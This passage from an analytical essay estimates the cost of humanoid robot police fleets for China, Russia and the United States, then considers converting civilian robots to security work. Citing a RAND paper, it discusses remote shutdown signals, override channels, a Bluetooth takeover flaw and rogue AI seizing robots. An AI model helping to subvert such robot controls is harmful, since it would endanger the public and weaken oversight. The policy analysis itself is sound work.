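At the average price, each country could buy its fleet for less than half of one year's spending, and would spread the purchase over several years. At UBTECH's price, China's fleet would cost a full year of its spending, and Russia's would cost considerably more than a year of its own. Replacing only the police with robots at $30,000 each would cost China $54 billion, Russia $21 billion and the United States $36 billion.

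Todd assumes that a fifth of the robots would need replacing each year and that annual maintenance would cost a third of the fleet's purchase price. Together, these would come to 53% of the purchase price every year, so upkeep would cost more than the original purchase within two years. China would pay about $80 billion a year at the lower robot price and $260 billion at the higher one.

Running the software could also be expensive at first. Todd estimated in January 2025 that it might cost as much as $10 an hour per robot, based on the price of OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. Controlling five million robots for 3,100 hours a year would then cost almost $160 billion a year, slightly more than the robots themselves. He expects AI to become about three times more efficient every year, which would already have cut the cost to about $1.50 an hour. Electricity for the whole fleet would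 cost only about half a billion dollars a year, at the 300 watts he gives for Optimus.

Whether robots would save money depends on how much the people they replace cost. In the middle case, replacing one job takes 1.25 robots, which cost about $20,000 a year at the average price and $64,000 at UBTECH's price, before software and support staff. American state and local governments spend roughly $240,000 a year for each sworn officer, including civilians, buildings and cars. Russia's internal security budget comes to less than $40,000 for each member of its police and paramilitary forces. If full-size robots worked, they could save the United States a lot of money, but Russia would lose money on them at today's prices. A Russian ruler would have to want them for their obedience, or because he can't recruit enough police.

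These prices are for civilian machines. Armour, secure radios, weapons and spare batteries would cost extra, and nobody has published a price for a humanoid fit for riot duty.

### Turning civilian robots into police

A state might not have to buy a separate fleet. If new software could turn worker robots to security work, as RethinkX claims, a country's worker robots would be a standing reserve. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that capable robots may be "one software update or hack away" from carrying out an attacker's orders.

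RethinkX writes about states that use their own robots, while Vermeer and colleagues are mainly concerned with foreign governments, criminals and rogue AI taking over robots in the United States. A ruler who turned his own country's robots on its residents would need the same technical access as those attackers, but he could get much of it by law or by threats.

RethinkX cites the American car plants that switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. The example supports fast production of military robots more than it supports treating worker robots as a ready-made reserve. The plants needed new tools and years of work, and they built new tanks and aircraft rather than converting cars already on the road. RethinkX concedes that a worker robot isn't ready for combat when it leaves the factory and would still need weapons, tougher construction and secure control.

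Many robots will lack the hardware for police or military work. One that greets visitors at a theme park, for example, may be too light to restrain an adult. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building each robot with only the abilities its job requires, with limits on speed, grip strength and onboard computing. They point out that a hacker can do far less harm with a robot vacuum cleaner than with a humanoid. These limits would hinder a ruler just as much as a hacker, since a software update can't make a motor stronger. But they would also make robots less useful at work, so companies will resist them.

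Ownership is a weaker obstacle. China's government could probably requisition robots from companies quickly. American owners could go to court, though the case might last longer than the emergency. Owners could also remove the batteries, and the state would then need people to collect the machines. If robots run warehouses and power stations, sending them to police the streets would stop deliveries and perhaps cut off the electricity that charges them.

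Makers may have more control than owners, because a robot normally accepts updates only from its manufacturer. A buyer with the machine in his workshop can still modify it over the maker's objections. RethinkX notes that several armies have modified Unitree's robots for military use, although the company says it did not authorise this. But converting a million robots overnight would require sending them all an update they would accept, so a ruler would need the makers' cooperation or their cryptographic keys.

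That favours China, whose companies make nearly all of the world's humanoids and whose government can pressure those companies in many ways. A Russian ruler with Chinese robots would depend on companies in Hangzhou and Shanghai to convert them, and those companies might be able to switch the robots off.

Some safeguards against hackers could also help a ruler take control of a country's robots. Vermeer and colleagues suggest requiring an encrypted channel through which authorised people can take control of a robot, regular updates at approved charging stations, and a remote shutdown signal. These measures would help police stop a hijacked robot, but they would also give whoever runs the system a way to reach every robot in the country. A president who controlled the agency running it wouldn't need to hack the robots. Requiring joint approval from a court, the maker and the owner for any change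 to a robot's purpose would reduce this risk, but it would slow the response to a real attack.

Hackers would also threaten the ruler. In September 2025 security researchers reported a flaw that let an attacker take over a Unitree robot by Bluetooth and then spread the attack to others nearby. One faulty message might disable a whole fleet that runs the same software, which couldn't happen to an army of people. Vermeer and colleagues also propose radio beacons to keep robots away from sensitive places. If protesters could copy the signal, they might clear a square of police robots with a small transmitter.

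By a rough calculation, conversion would add little in the next few years. At the middle growth rate, factories would build about 3.8 million humanoids between the start of 2026 and the end of 2031. If a quarter are full-size, the state can reach half of those, and four fifths of these work after conversion, it gains about 380,000 machines. That is about a fifth of the 1.8 million that China's police alone would require, even if all the robots were in China.

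In a fully automated economy, a government could draw on robots built for other work. The model in Binder's series reaches hundreds of millions of robots within eight years of AGI. If one in twenty of 200 million robots could do security work, the government would have 10 million available, twice the middle estimate for China's fleet, without building any police robots. Production time would then hardly matter, and the main obstacle would be getting control of robots that other people own.
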